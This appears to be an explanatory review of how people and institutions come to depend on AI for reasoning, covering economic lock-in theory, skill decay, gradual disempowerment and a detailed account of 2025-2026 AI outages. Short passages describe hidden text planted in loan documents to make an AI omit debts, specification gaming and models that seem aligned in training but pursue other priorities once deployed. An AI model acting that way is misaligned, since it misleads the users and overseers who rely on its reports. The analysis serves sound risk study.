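# Dependence on AI for Reasoning: Lock-in and What Happens When Systems Fail, Are Compromised or Serve Other Interests

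## What it means to depend on AI for reasoning

A person or institution depends on an AI system if losing it would leave them doing a task much worse, or unable to do it at all. These systems are mostly large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise documents, write code and comment on arguments in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. People have long depended on machines to lift, calculate and keep records. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many have also begun to hand over parts of analysing, deciding, writing and checking. That raises the question of what happens if the systems stop working, someone tampers with them, or whoever controls them wants something different from their users.

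### Use, reliance and dependence

Suppose an office of ten analysts writes credit reports for a bank. In each report, an analyst judges whether a company is likely to repay a loan. She gives the company's accounts to an AI system, asks it for a draft, and then asks the same system to check the draft for mistakes.

Using an AI system becomes reliance when a person acts on its output, for instance when an analyst sends a report to the bank without working through the figures herself. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. An analyst with serious doubts about the system still relies on it if she sends its draft to meet a deadline. The paper defines overreliance as relying on a system beyond its capabilities, either by accepting a wrong output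 or by delegating something that should have stayed with a person. Relying too little is also a mistake, since an analyst who ignores good advice writes a worse report than she needed to.

Dependence concerns what would happen without the system, so counting how often people log in does not measure it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish a single act of overreliance from "overdependence", a lasting pattern in which people substitute the system for their own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. An analyst might accept one wrong figure and still be able to write the report by hand. An office might check every line of every AI draft and have nobody left who could write one without the system.

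People can become dependent on AI through deskilling, which means losing an ability through lack of practice or never acquiring it, like a junior analyst who has never written a report unaided. But an office can also become dependent even if its staff keep their skills. If a bank orders three times as many reports because AI speeds up drafting, or its managers cut the number of analysts from ten to four, the analysts may be as good as ever and still unable to keep up without AI.

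None of this is bad in itself; the office depends on electricity as well. It matters a lot whether the office has a fallback, a tested way of working without the main system, using human skill or another tool. It also matters how hard it would be to leave. The switching cost is the money, time and output lost in moving to another system or back to unaided work. When that cost is so high that people stay even though they would be better off with another arrangement, the situation is called lock-in, which economists have modelled for older technologies.

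### Why reasoning is a special case

Ibrahim and colleagues compare dependence on AI with dependence on the pocket calculator. Losing speed at mental arithmetic is arguably a small worry, because calculators are highly reliable, arithmetic is a narrow skill and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models, by contrast, are not yet reliable on everything people ask of them. The skills at risk (critical reasoning, writing and judgment) are also connected, so someone who gets worse at weighing evidence is likely to be worse at it away from the computer too.

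Recovery is also harder. When a forklift breaks down, the warehouse staff can see that it has stopped, and they can still reason about what to do. If the credit office's system starts to understate companies' debts, an analyst has to read a fluent report and sense that the conclusion doesn't follow from the accounts, an ability she developed largely by writing such reports. The office then has to decide which past reports to recheck, how to recheck them, and what to tell the bank. Noticing the fault and planning the recovery both take reasoning, which the analysts may have handed over to the system.

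Ibrahim and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which people who stop solving problems themselves become worse at judging when to trust the system. The credit office has made its problem worse by using the same system to draft and to check, since whatever caused the mistake in the draft may also cause the check to miss it.

The strength of this argument depends on whether people who stop writing for themselves can still check the work. They may be able to, since judging is often easier than producing, and a manager who has questioned analysts for twenty years does not forget how. People who use AI to write also don't necessarily hand over the thinking. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort. These answers are self-reported,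 and people can work as hard as before while practising different skills.

Better models would make fewer ordinary errors, and in that respect they would be more like calculators. But even a very accurate model can be tampered with, and it can suddenly become unavailable or start serving someone else's purposes.

### How many people use AI, and how heavily

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). In July, the company said its models reached more than two million businesses, CTV News reported.

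The most detailed figures on work come from the United States. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker for August 2026 reports that 16% of employees use AI daily in their jobs, 32% use it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use is higher in the sort of office described above, at 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and higher still in technology, at 44%. The most common uses are writing, editing and research, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

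Most of this use is light. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports figures from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed respondents used generative AI for work, but it took up only 6.3% of all working hours. If users work about as long as everyone else, they spend roughly 14% of their working hours using it, or between five and six hours in a forty-hour week. The tracker's estimate of the time saved is 2.2% of all working hours. That is a fair first guess at the working time that would be lost without the tools if everyone could go back to the old way of working, but people who depend on the tools can't.

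Outside work the pattern is similar. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in a February survey that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily and 4% use them almost constantly. In March, the polling company Ipsos (2026) asked 1,032 American AI users about the day in the past week when they had used AI most. On that day, 62% had done one or two quick tasks, and 6% had used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily.

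*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, comes closer to measuring dependence. It reports a July survey of 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. Among those who analyse data, 46% use AI for it, though AI usually does only part of a task. One in five respondents said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Their organisations may no longer have that coworker or contractor, and the survey did not ask whether the organisations could get them back. Workers kept 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. The outputs may have been good, or workers may have read them carelessly, and Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality.

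Newer products show people less of the AI's work. In September 2026, OpenAI launched always-available agents called "dots". An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, says that dots contact their user only when something needs review or attention. They ask permission before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software. These checks are sensible, but a slanted paragraph in a credit report would not trigger any of them.

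### Four ways a system can fail its users

An outage is a period when an AI service is unavailable or too slow to use. During one, the analysts in the credit office see an error message and know at once that there is a problem, as users did in the outages of September 2026.

Compromise is tampering with a system's training, instructions, data or connections so that it no longer serves its users. A company that wants a loan might hide text in its accounts telling the AI system to ignore certain debts. The analyst would still get a well-written report. This is a silent failure, in which the system keeps answering but its answers are wrong or slanted.

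Capture means that a company, government or group controls access to an AI system, or the system's answers, and has interests that diverge from the users'. It can be open, as when a government orders a provider to cut off foreign customers, or hidden, as when a provider tilts answers towards a business partner. Providers have interests besides their users'. For example, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts the company's advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Selling advertisements gives a company a motive to favour advertisers, but does not show that it slants its answers.

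A misaligned model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, even though no one has tampered with it. If developers trained a model on reviewers' approval, it might learn to write reports that reviewers like, which are not always correct. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this specification gaming, where a system meets its objective as written but not the purpose behind it. The paper also discusses models that appear aligned during training but show other priorities once in use, so testing a model before buying it would offer only weak protection.

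| Failure | Who or what causes it | Can users see it? | How long does it last? | Does switching provider help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Accident, overload or an attack on the service | Yes | Usually hours, sometimes days | Yes, unless both providers run on the same failed infrastructure |
| Compromise | An outsider or insider who tampers | Often not | Until someone finds and removes the tampering | Yes if the fault is in the provider's model; no if it is in the user's own documents or connections |
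| Capture | A company, government or group with control | Loss of access, yes; slanted answers, often not | As long as the control lasts, possibly years | Only if the new provider is outside the same control |
| Misaligned model | Training that produced unintended aims | Often not | Until developers find the fault and correct it | Only if the new model does not share the fault |

Grey and Segerie also sort AI risks by cause into misuse, where people intend harm; misalignment, where the system goes wrong despite good intentions; and systemic risks, which emerge from the way AI fits into society. Compromise mostly falls under misuse. They count dependence itself, which they call "enfeeblement", as a systemic risk, and it can develop without any system behaving badly. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, someone who corrupts a model's training may leave it with aims of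 its own. Here that counts as compromise, because someone tampered with the system.

Whether people notice a failure makes the largest practical difference. A fallback is of little use to people who do not know they need it, and an office with excellent plans for an outage could use a compromised model for months without noticing. Records of failures are skewed for the same reason. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, and found that cases of overreliance had grown as AI spread. The database includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

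Redundancy means keeping more than one way to do a task, so that one failure does not stop it. Having a second AI provider to switch to may not achieve this if both services rent the same data centre or learned from the same tampered data. When apparently separate systems fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same worry about whole sectors, where many institutions buy the same AI system and so share its weaknesses. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without its developer's continued consent, protects an office against losing access, but not against any slant or hidden fault in those files.

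### Four grades of harm

The damage from any of these failures falls into one of four grades:

- Slower work: the analysts finish the same reports to the same standard, but late.
- Worse work: the reports go out with more mistakes, weaker arguments or a slant.
- Tasks that stop: the office cannot produce reports at all until the system returns or it finds a replacement.
- Essential services that fail: the trouble reaches the public, for instance because people cannot make payments, get hospital treatment or use electricity.

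The order reflects how much stops working, which does not always match how much damage follows. A week without credit reports may cost the bank less than a year of reports that understate debts. Outages mainly slow or stop work, while silent failures mainly make it worse, and either could in principle bring down an essential service. Grey and Segerie use a scale that extends to much larger harms. They class a city's traffic breakdown or a regional power cut as local harm, and reserve "catastrophic" for events that affect around a tenth of the world's population.

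### What each kind of evidence can show

- Outage records show how often services fail and for how long, but not what their users lost.
- A natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control (such as a ban or an outage) that changes access almost at random, shows what sudden loss does to real work, usually over a short period.
- Controlled experiments can establish that AI use caused a change in performance, typically on small tasks over minutes or weeks.
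- Field observation and surveys follow people in their ordinary jobs for longer, where it is harder to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.
- Case reports of tampering, misaligned models or control by a company or government prove that a failure can happen and leave its frequency unknown.
- Comparisons with older automation, such as autopilots, draw on decades of experience with machines that did much narrower work.

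## Theory: how dependence becomes hard to reverse

An office that regrets its choice of AI system can cancel the subscription, but it may no longer be able to write credit reports on its own, and that ability may decline every year even if the AI stays the same. Economists worked out much of the relevant theory in the 1980s, using typewriters and railways as examples. The theory explains well why people stay with one technology when a rival might serve them better. It is less useful for understanding people who can no longer manage without any such technology, which is probably the bigger worry with AI.

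### How an early choice becomes fixed

The best-known example is the keyboard layout. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these machines, and rival designs that avoided the jamming were already coming onto the market. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

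David traces QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and suited the layout from the start. Employers then wanted machines that matched the skills of the available typists, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had, so each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout more attractive to others. Retraining typists was expensive, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the makers of rival machines adopted QWERTY. Everybody was still free to choose another keyboard, but hardly anyone had a reason to. Economists call this path dependence, because the result depends on the order of events, including accidents, as well as on the merits of the options.

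Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled this kind of process mathematically. The model's main assumption is increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful to the next adopter as more people adopt it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, illustrates the model with small numbers. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks the one with the higher value to them at that moment. Before anyone has adopted either technology, half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, while the other half prefer B by the same margin. Every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its value for the next person.

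At first people follow their own taste and the lead shifts back and forth. But suppose A reaches 80 adopters while B has 50. Someone who leans towards B would now get 16 from A (8 plus 8) and only 15 from B (10 plus 5), so she picks A, and so does everyone after her. This happens once the lead exceeds 20, which is the strength of people's preference for the trailing technology (here 2) divided by the value that each extra adopter adds (here 0.1). *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* contains the general rule. A and B start with an even chance of winning, but by the standard formula for random walks, a lead of ten, which can easily come from luck, raises the leader's chance to about three in four.

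Nobody loses much in that version, since neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case where one is:

| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A. A is now slightly better for the next adopter, while B would still give them 4. They also choose A, as does everyone after them, so nobody adopts B. Each adopter chooses sensibly at the time, but a hundred of them get a total of 1,450 from A, when they would have got 1,750 from B.

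The mistake also becomes more expensive to correct. In this example, a subsidy of a little over 6 would persuade the first adopter to choose B, but once ninety people have chosen A, the next one would need more than 15. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the paper, Arthur (1983) concludes that small government subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing, while large ones may switch the whole market to it.

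This argument depends on increasing returns. Arthur's counterexample is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Technologies with diminishing returns like this tend to share the market. AI seems to have some increasing and some diminishing returns. More users bring a provider more revenue and more compatible software, but they also compete for the same chips and electricity.

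### How common is harmful lock-in?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, think harmful lock-in is much rarer than these models suggest. Many early choices persist without doing harm, such as which side a person parts their hair on. Others turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen, but they don't consider these inefficient either, given what people knew at the time. The troubling case is what they call third-degree path dependence, in which people could have known about a better option that was worth switching to, but still failed to take it.

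They argue that such cases should be rare because somebody can usually make money by preventing them. If B is worth 300 more than A to a hundred adopters, the owner of B can pay the early ones to take it and recover the money from the later ones. A can win only if someone knows that B is better but fails to profit from it, and the adopters look only at today's payoff.

Their history of home video supports this. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but that head start was not enough to keep it in the lead. VHS tapes could record for longer, and within months of arriving, VHS was outselling Beta. By 1983 Beta's world share was down to 12%.

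The evidence for the keyboard story has also weakened. David had repeated US Navy findings that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout recovered its cost within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments dubious and pointed to studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert reports a later expert estimate of about 10%, but accepts their main point that switching would cost more than it saved.

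David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that his critics had defined the problem so narrowly that few cases could qualify. They counted only situations that everyone would gain by leaving, even after paying all the costs of leaving, and rational people would already have left those. David uses "lock-in" for a situation that people escape only when something changes from outside, such as a new technology or regulation. The cost of getting everyone to move together is usually what keeps them there. He also argues that the cost of escape is itself a harm if a different start would have avoided it. Companies were right to repair old software before the year 2000, for example, but part of what they spent was a delayed cost of earlier decisions.

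The strongest real case is probably the small coal wagon, which British railways kept until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites research by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the small wagons. Collieries owned many of these, and the law obliged the railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways. People had known about the problem since at least 1915, but that was not enough to solve it.

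David said in 1985 that how often people get locked in to an inferior technology is an empirical question. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), who are critics of the idea, find no empirical support for such lock-in in private markets, but add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". This gap matters for AI because courts, schools and tax offices also use it, and they do not go out of business when a rival makes a better choice.

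The critics' argument fits AI better than it fit keyboards in one respect, because companies own the leading AI systems and can subsidise early users. This makes a plainly worse system less likely to win. But the owner later recovers the subsidy by charging users above cost, and the harder it is for them to leave, the more it can charge.

Switching between AI providers may be fairly easy, since people instruct most of these systems in ordinary language and can use the same skill with a new one. Rules on leaving a provider could make it easier still. Going back to unaided work is different, because the ability to work without AI deteriorates when people don't use it.

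### Why unaided reasoning gets harder to return to

**Skills decay.** Suppose the credit office produces 100 units of work a year with AI and would produce 80 without it. The analysts never work without AI, so their skill at doing so falls by 10% a year.

| Years without practice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output without AI | 80 | 72 | 65 | 58 | 52 | 47 |
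| Loss during an outage | 20 | 28 | 35 | 42 | 48 | 53 |

After five years, the annual rate of loss during an outage has grown from 20 to 53, though the AI has not changed. The most that the office would pay to keep the system has grown by the same amount. The AI would seem much more valuable than before to a manager looking at the accounts.

It may even be reasonable for her to let this happen. Suppose that working unaided for one day in ten would keep the analysts' skill at 80. That would reduce output by 2 units a year, a tenth of the original gap of 20. By the fifth year, it would reduce the loss during an outage by 33 units a year. The practice raises total output only if the AI is down for more than about 6% of the time, or around 15 working days a year. A manager who expects a few hours of downtime will skip it. Her calculation leaves out the risk that the provider raises its price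 or withdraws for good, and the analysts' ability to spot a wrong answer, which they need on ordinary days too.

The 10% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 2% a year, unaided output after five years would still be 72. Skills might also fall for a while and then level off, or come back after a week of practice. Researchers have begun to measure skill loss in experiments and workplaces. The illustration also assumes that people never practise, so it fits a heavy user far better than a typical one, who still does most work without AI.

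**Offices stop hiring trainees.** An office can lose the ability to write reports without AI even if no analyst forgets how. If two of its ten analysts leave each year and it hires no trainees, then after five years nobody there will have written a report unaided. Recovery would then take as long as training an analyst from scratch.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls part of this "anticipatory disinvestment". Employers and students who expect AI to soon take over a task have less reason to invest in learning it, so the supply of skilled people can shrink before AI is good enough to replace them. That shortage then makes AI more necessary. David noticed a related problem among typists, whose employers had little reason to pay for general training that a worker could take to another firm. Similarly, every credit office might want experienced analysts to be available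 but prefer that others train them.

A fall in trainee hiring would not prove that this is happening, because firms also cut junior posts when business is slow. Beginners might also learn to judge credit risk by some new method, such as checking AI drafts against the accounts. That would preserve much of the ability if checking drafts teaches the same skills as writing them.

**Workflows are rebuilt.** Once drafting is fast, the bank may order more reports, set shorter deadlines and feed the results directly into its lending software. It then has little use for what the analysts could produce without AI, however skilled they are. As with the coal wagons, changing one part achieves little while the other parts stay as they are. David expected the costliest cases to arise when a technology is deeply embedded in many activities at once. Where AI has replaced a contractor, as in some of the cases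 Epoch AI counted, going back also depends on whether the old instructions still exist and the contractor is still in business.

**Competition makes it hard to abstain.** In the illustration, an office that refuses AI needs 25% more staff time per report (100 divided by 80). If the AI is cheap and customers can't tell the reports apart, that office will lose business. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to spread from routine tasks to investment and other decisions, as firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that give it up.

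This is harder to fix than the keyboard case, where if all typists and employers had agreed to switch to a better layout, none of them would have wanted to switch back. Credit offices that all agreed to preserve their unaided skills would each be tempted to cheat and undercut the others, so someone would have to enforce the agreement.

Governments can face the same temptation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressure to use AI in defence and other critical work and to give it broader permissions. They think this will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have so much access that a malfunction could cause a loss of control.

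The pressure to use AI weakens if abstaining has its own advantages. A bank that has lost money on a faulty AI report may pay extra for an analyst who can explain every figure. Regulators can also require human work, which removes AI's cost advantage for everyone they cover, but not for competitors abroad.

### When the right to leave outlasts the ability

Kulveit and colleagues apply the competition argument to whole societies. They claim that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need human labour and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people entirely. If AI takes over this work, that need disappears, and people also lose much of their power to steer. A strike achieves little when AI can do the strikers' work. A state that taxes AI profits instead of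 wages has less reason to keep its citizens content.

This can happen without any change in the law. Citizens could keep every formal right they have now, and might even be richer, while having less and less influence over the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from an absolute form in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

The same reasoning applies to a single institution. A tax authority might keep the contractual right to cancel its AI service at thirty days' notice but have nobody left who could assess a complicated return. Cancelling would then do more immediate damage than putting up with a bad service. The provider would know this, so threatening to leave would no longer give the authority much leverage in a negotiation.

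That is still far from a permanent loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have real decision rights, substitutes for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if every realistic way of regaining control fails, and each step towards that outcome needs its own evidence or argument. The tax authority might be able to recover with the help of retired inspectors, a neighbouring country's staff or a second AI system, though each option would have drawbacks.

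Human institutions drift because people die and their successors reinterpret the rules. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI that could match people at all intellectual work might remove that source of change, because an institution could store its goals exactly and have AI systems pursue them for millions of years or more. The argument is about technical feasibility, and whether anyone would build such an institution or succeed in protecting it from rivals is a separate question.

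In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models learn people's opinions from text, repeat them to users, and then learn from the text those users write. This loop would make opinions more uniform and false ones harder to correct. They found sustained drops in the diversity of ideas in real conversations after the release of new GPT models, which fits the hypothesis. But a new release can also change who uses a model and what they use it for, so the finding is far from proof. If the hypothesis is right, dependence could weaken people's wish to stop relying on AI as well as their ability to stop.

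### Will people and institutions adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree that all this will happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change their habits, rules and staffing before they can use it well. They expect organisations to be especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, firms and governments will notice problems and respond while the problems are still limited.

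Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that gradual-disempowerment scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in real societies also argue, organise and resist, so he thinks the path may branch or reverse. He still expects serious social conflict and counts lock-in among the forces at work.

This criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that the companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That could certainly happen, but it is a prediction about who would win a political fight, and Jedlička is right that the scenario needs much more evidence on this point than it has.

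The usage surveys partly support the idea that change is slow, since access to AI has spread much faster than heavy use at work. But slow change helps only if people use the time to adapt, and gradual skill loss is easy to miss. In the illustration, the office would see nothing wrong in any of the five years unless it had an outage or tested itself. The history of railways suggests that adaptation can be quick when the cost is visible and the parties can cooperate. North American companies soon settled on a common track width once long-distance traffic grew. Spain still has its own track width because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion.

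The tipping point in Arthur's model and the growth of the outage loss in the illustration are mathematics, and they hold for anyone who accepts the starting numbers. The following premises are empirical:

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| An AI system becomes more useful as more people adopt it | Users move freely between providers, or rising costs cancel the benefits of scale |
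| Unpractised reasoning skills fade quickly and return slowly | Heavy users regain their old standard after a few days of unaided work |
| AI causes employers to train fewer beginners | Trainee hiring holds up in the occupations that use AI most |
| Organisations that abstain from AI lose out | Customers pay more for human work, or AI errors cancel the savings |
| A formal right to withdraw loses its practical force | Institutions cancel AI services and carry on at an acceptable standard |
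| Ability disappears faster than institutions respond | Institutions measure unaided performance and restore it before they need it |

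## Observed outages of AI services

The big AI services work more than 99% of the time, and outages usually end within hours. They still matter for the study of dependence, because within a morning of an outage the credit office would learn whether its analysts can still write a report without AI. In the most striking case so far, on 3 September 2026, three rival services failed together, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI.

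### How often and for how long

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the availability figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published for the 90 days to early September 2026. ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%, which come to about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. Claude's API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, was down for about 11 hours. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the API's downtime at roughly 20 hours over the 90 days to late April, which is poor by the usual standards of business software.

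In the earlier illustration, keeping the credit analysts in practice was worthwhile only if the AI was down for more than about 6% of the time. Even if all 20 hours of outages had fallen during the office's 40-hour working weeks, the office would have been without AI for only about 4% of its working time, so ordinary outages alone would not have justified keeping the analysts in practice.

The published percentages probably overstate the services' reliability slightly. OpenAI reported that two incidents, on 23 and 25 July 2026, lasted a total of 487 minutes. An availability of 99.64% over 90 days allows only 467 minutes of downtime, and OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July alone. The percentage presumably gives less weight to periods when only some users had trouble. OpenAI reported 100% availability for its coding tool, Codex, although the incidents on 23 and 25 July both caused errors for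 some Codex users. Some offices could therefore have had much more disruption than these averages suggest, while others may have noticed none.

### What user reports can measure

Downdetector, a website run independently of the AI companies, collects users' reports that a service isn't working. Its owner, Ookla, analysed 471 days of American reports, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. The combined total for ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot rose from 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a summary on an engineering society's blog.

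Much of the apparent collapse in reliability may be due to growth in use. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 days. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* says that hardly anyone reported problems with Claude in early 2025, and that steady reports began only in mid-July, as more people started using it. The median covers the full 471 days, as nocode.tech points out, so Ookla judged Claude's busy months against a baseline that included its quiet ones. If a service's users increase tenfold and the same share of them report each fault, a fault that used to bring 200 reports will bring 2,000. It might then count as a major disruption when it did not before, though the service is no less reliable.

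ChatGPT, by contrast, drew about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025 but had only two high-signal days in the following quarter, partly because it gets more than a thousand reports on an ordinary day. Its median daily count fell from 2,157 reports in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, while OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users, so ChatGPT probably became more reliable over that year. Anthropic's own figures confirm that Claude's availability was poor in the spring, so its problems were not just a product of the method.

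User reports can reveal an outage quickly. On 3 September, complaints on Downdetector spiked before the companies posted anything on their status pages. The reports are less useful for finding causes, because users who can't log in don't know whether the fault lies in the model, the login system or a network in between. They are also a poor way to compare services. ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 reports that morning and Claude at about 1,400, though Claude was out for longer.

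### 3 September 2026

The times below are in Pacific Time. They come from the companies' statements and status pages, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Reports differ by a few minutes.

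| Service | Began | Ended | Length | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | 2 h 53 min | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 am | 10:05 am | 3 h 35 min | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | 8:17 am | 34 min | A routing error |
| Gemini | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unknown | None; Google announced no outage |

The 34 minutes for ChatGPT covers only the routing error. OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors and kept the incident open on its status page for almost two hours. Estimates of how long all three services had problems at the same time therefore vary. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculates 93 minutes, which treats ChatGPT as faulty until Claude recovered. Counting only the routing error gives an overlap of 34 minutes.

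CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no Gemini incident in Google's service history for that day, although some Gemini users also complained and a few outlets described a four-company outage.

Nobody has established a shared cause for the outages. Much of the coverage blamed a regional failure at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Azure's public incident history. Amazon and Google reported no downtime in their clouds. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were "operating normally" and that any report to the contrary was wrong.

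The Memphis site is a more plausible link, at least between Claude and Grok. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre there whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 276,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic planned to use the site to answer requests from paying Claude subscribers (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference*, 2026), so a failure there could interrupt Claude directly. Claude and Grok began to fail within seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised afterwards to its "impacted compute partners".

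SpaceXAI did not name those partners or say what had gone wrong in Memphis. Anthropic has not said whether its problem was connected, and it also rents computers from several other companies. If Anthropic does use all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so a single fault would have to have affected both sets of machines. One of Claude's models had also failed for 19 minutes earlier that morning, well before Grok's trouble began.

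ChatGPT's outage is harder still to fit into a common explanation. It began more than an hour after the others, and OpenAI has no known connection with the Memphis site. Some people on X suggested that users locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. That could happen, but OpenAI attributed the failure to a routing error and did not mention a surge. The timing may also have been a coincidence. OpenAI logged 19 incidents in August, and if incidents occur at random at that rate, at least one will begin in about 7% of three-hour periods. Many of the 19 were probably smaller, so a coincidence on this scale was less likely than that in any one period, but the chance of one over a year of frequent outages is not negligible.

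Because Anthropic leases computers from xAI, a competitor, a credit office using Claude depends partly on xAI, perhaps without knowing it. Musk has reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI does things that "harm humanity", and he would presumably decide what counts as harm. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) calls this a new kind of supply chain risk.

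### Why AI services fail

OpenAI's accounts of its other outages are more informative. The longest began late on 9 June 2025, when a daily update to the operating system on its servers restarted a program that manages their network connections. The program conflicted with another one, and many servers lost their connection to the network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly, so full recovery took more than 15 hours.

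Later failures followed a similar course. On 4 March 2026, an internal scheduling system ran a large backlog of jobs at once, and OpenAI lost capacity for half an hour. On 2 June, a settings change overloaded equipment shared by several products. The system that limits how often people can use Codex then malfunctioned and, according to OpenAI, turned users away as if they had made too many requests. Users could see that something was wrong, but the error message gave the wrong reason.

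The outage of 23 July began during routine network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers. The provider's software extended the work to more devices than intended, removing routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. Service was recovering when the provider's automatic defences against attacks began to drop traffic in other regions, causing a second wave of errors. The incident lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). Two days later, OpenAI's engineers reversed a faulty settings update within an hour, but a bug had prevented them from blocking the update properly, so an automated system reapplied it and they had to reverse it again.

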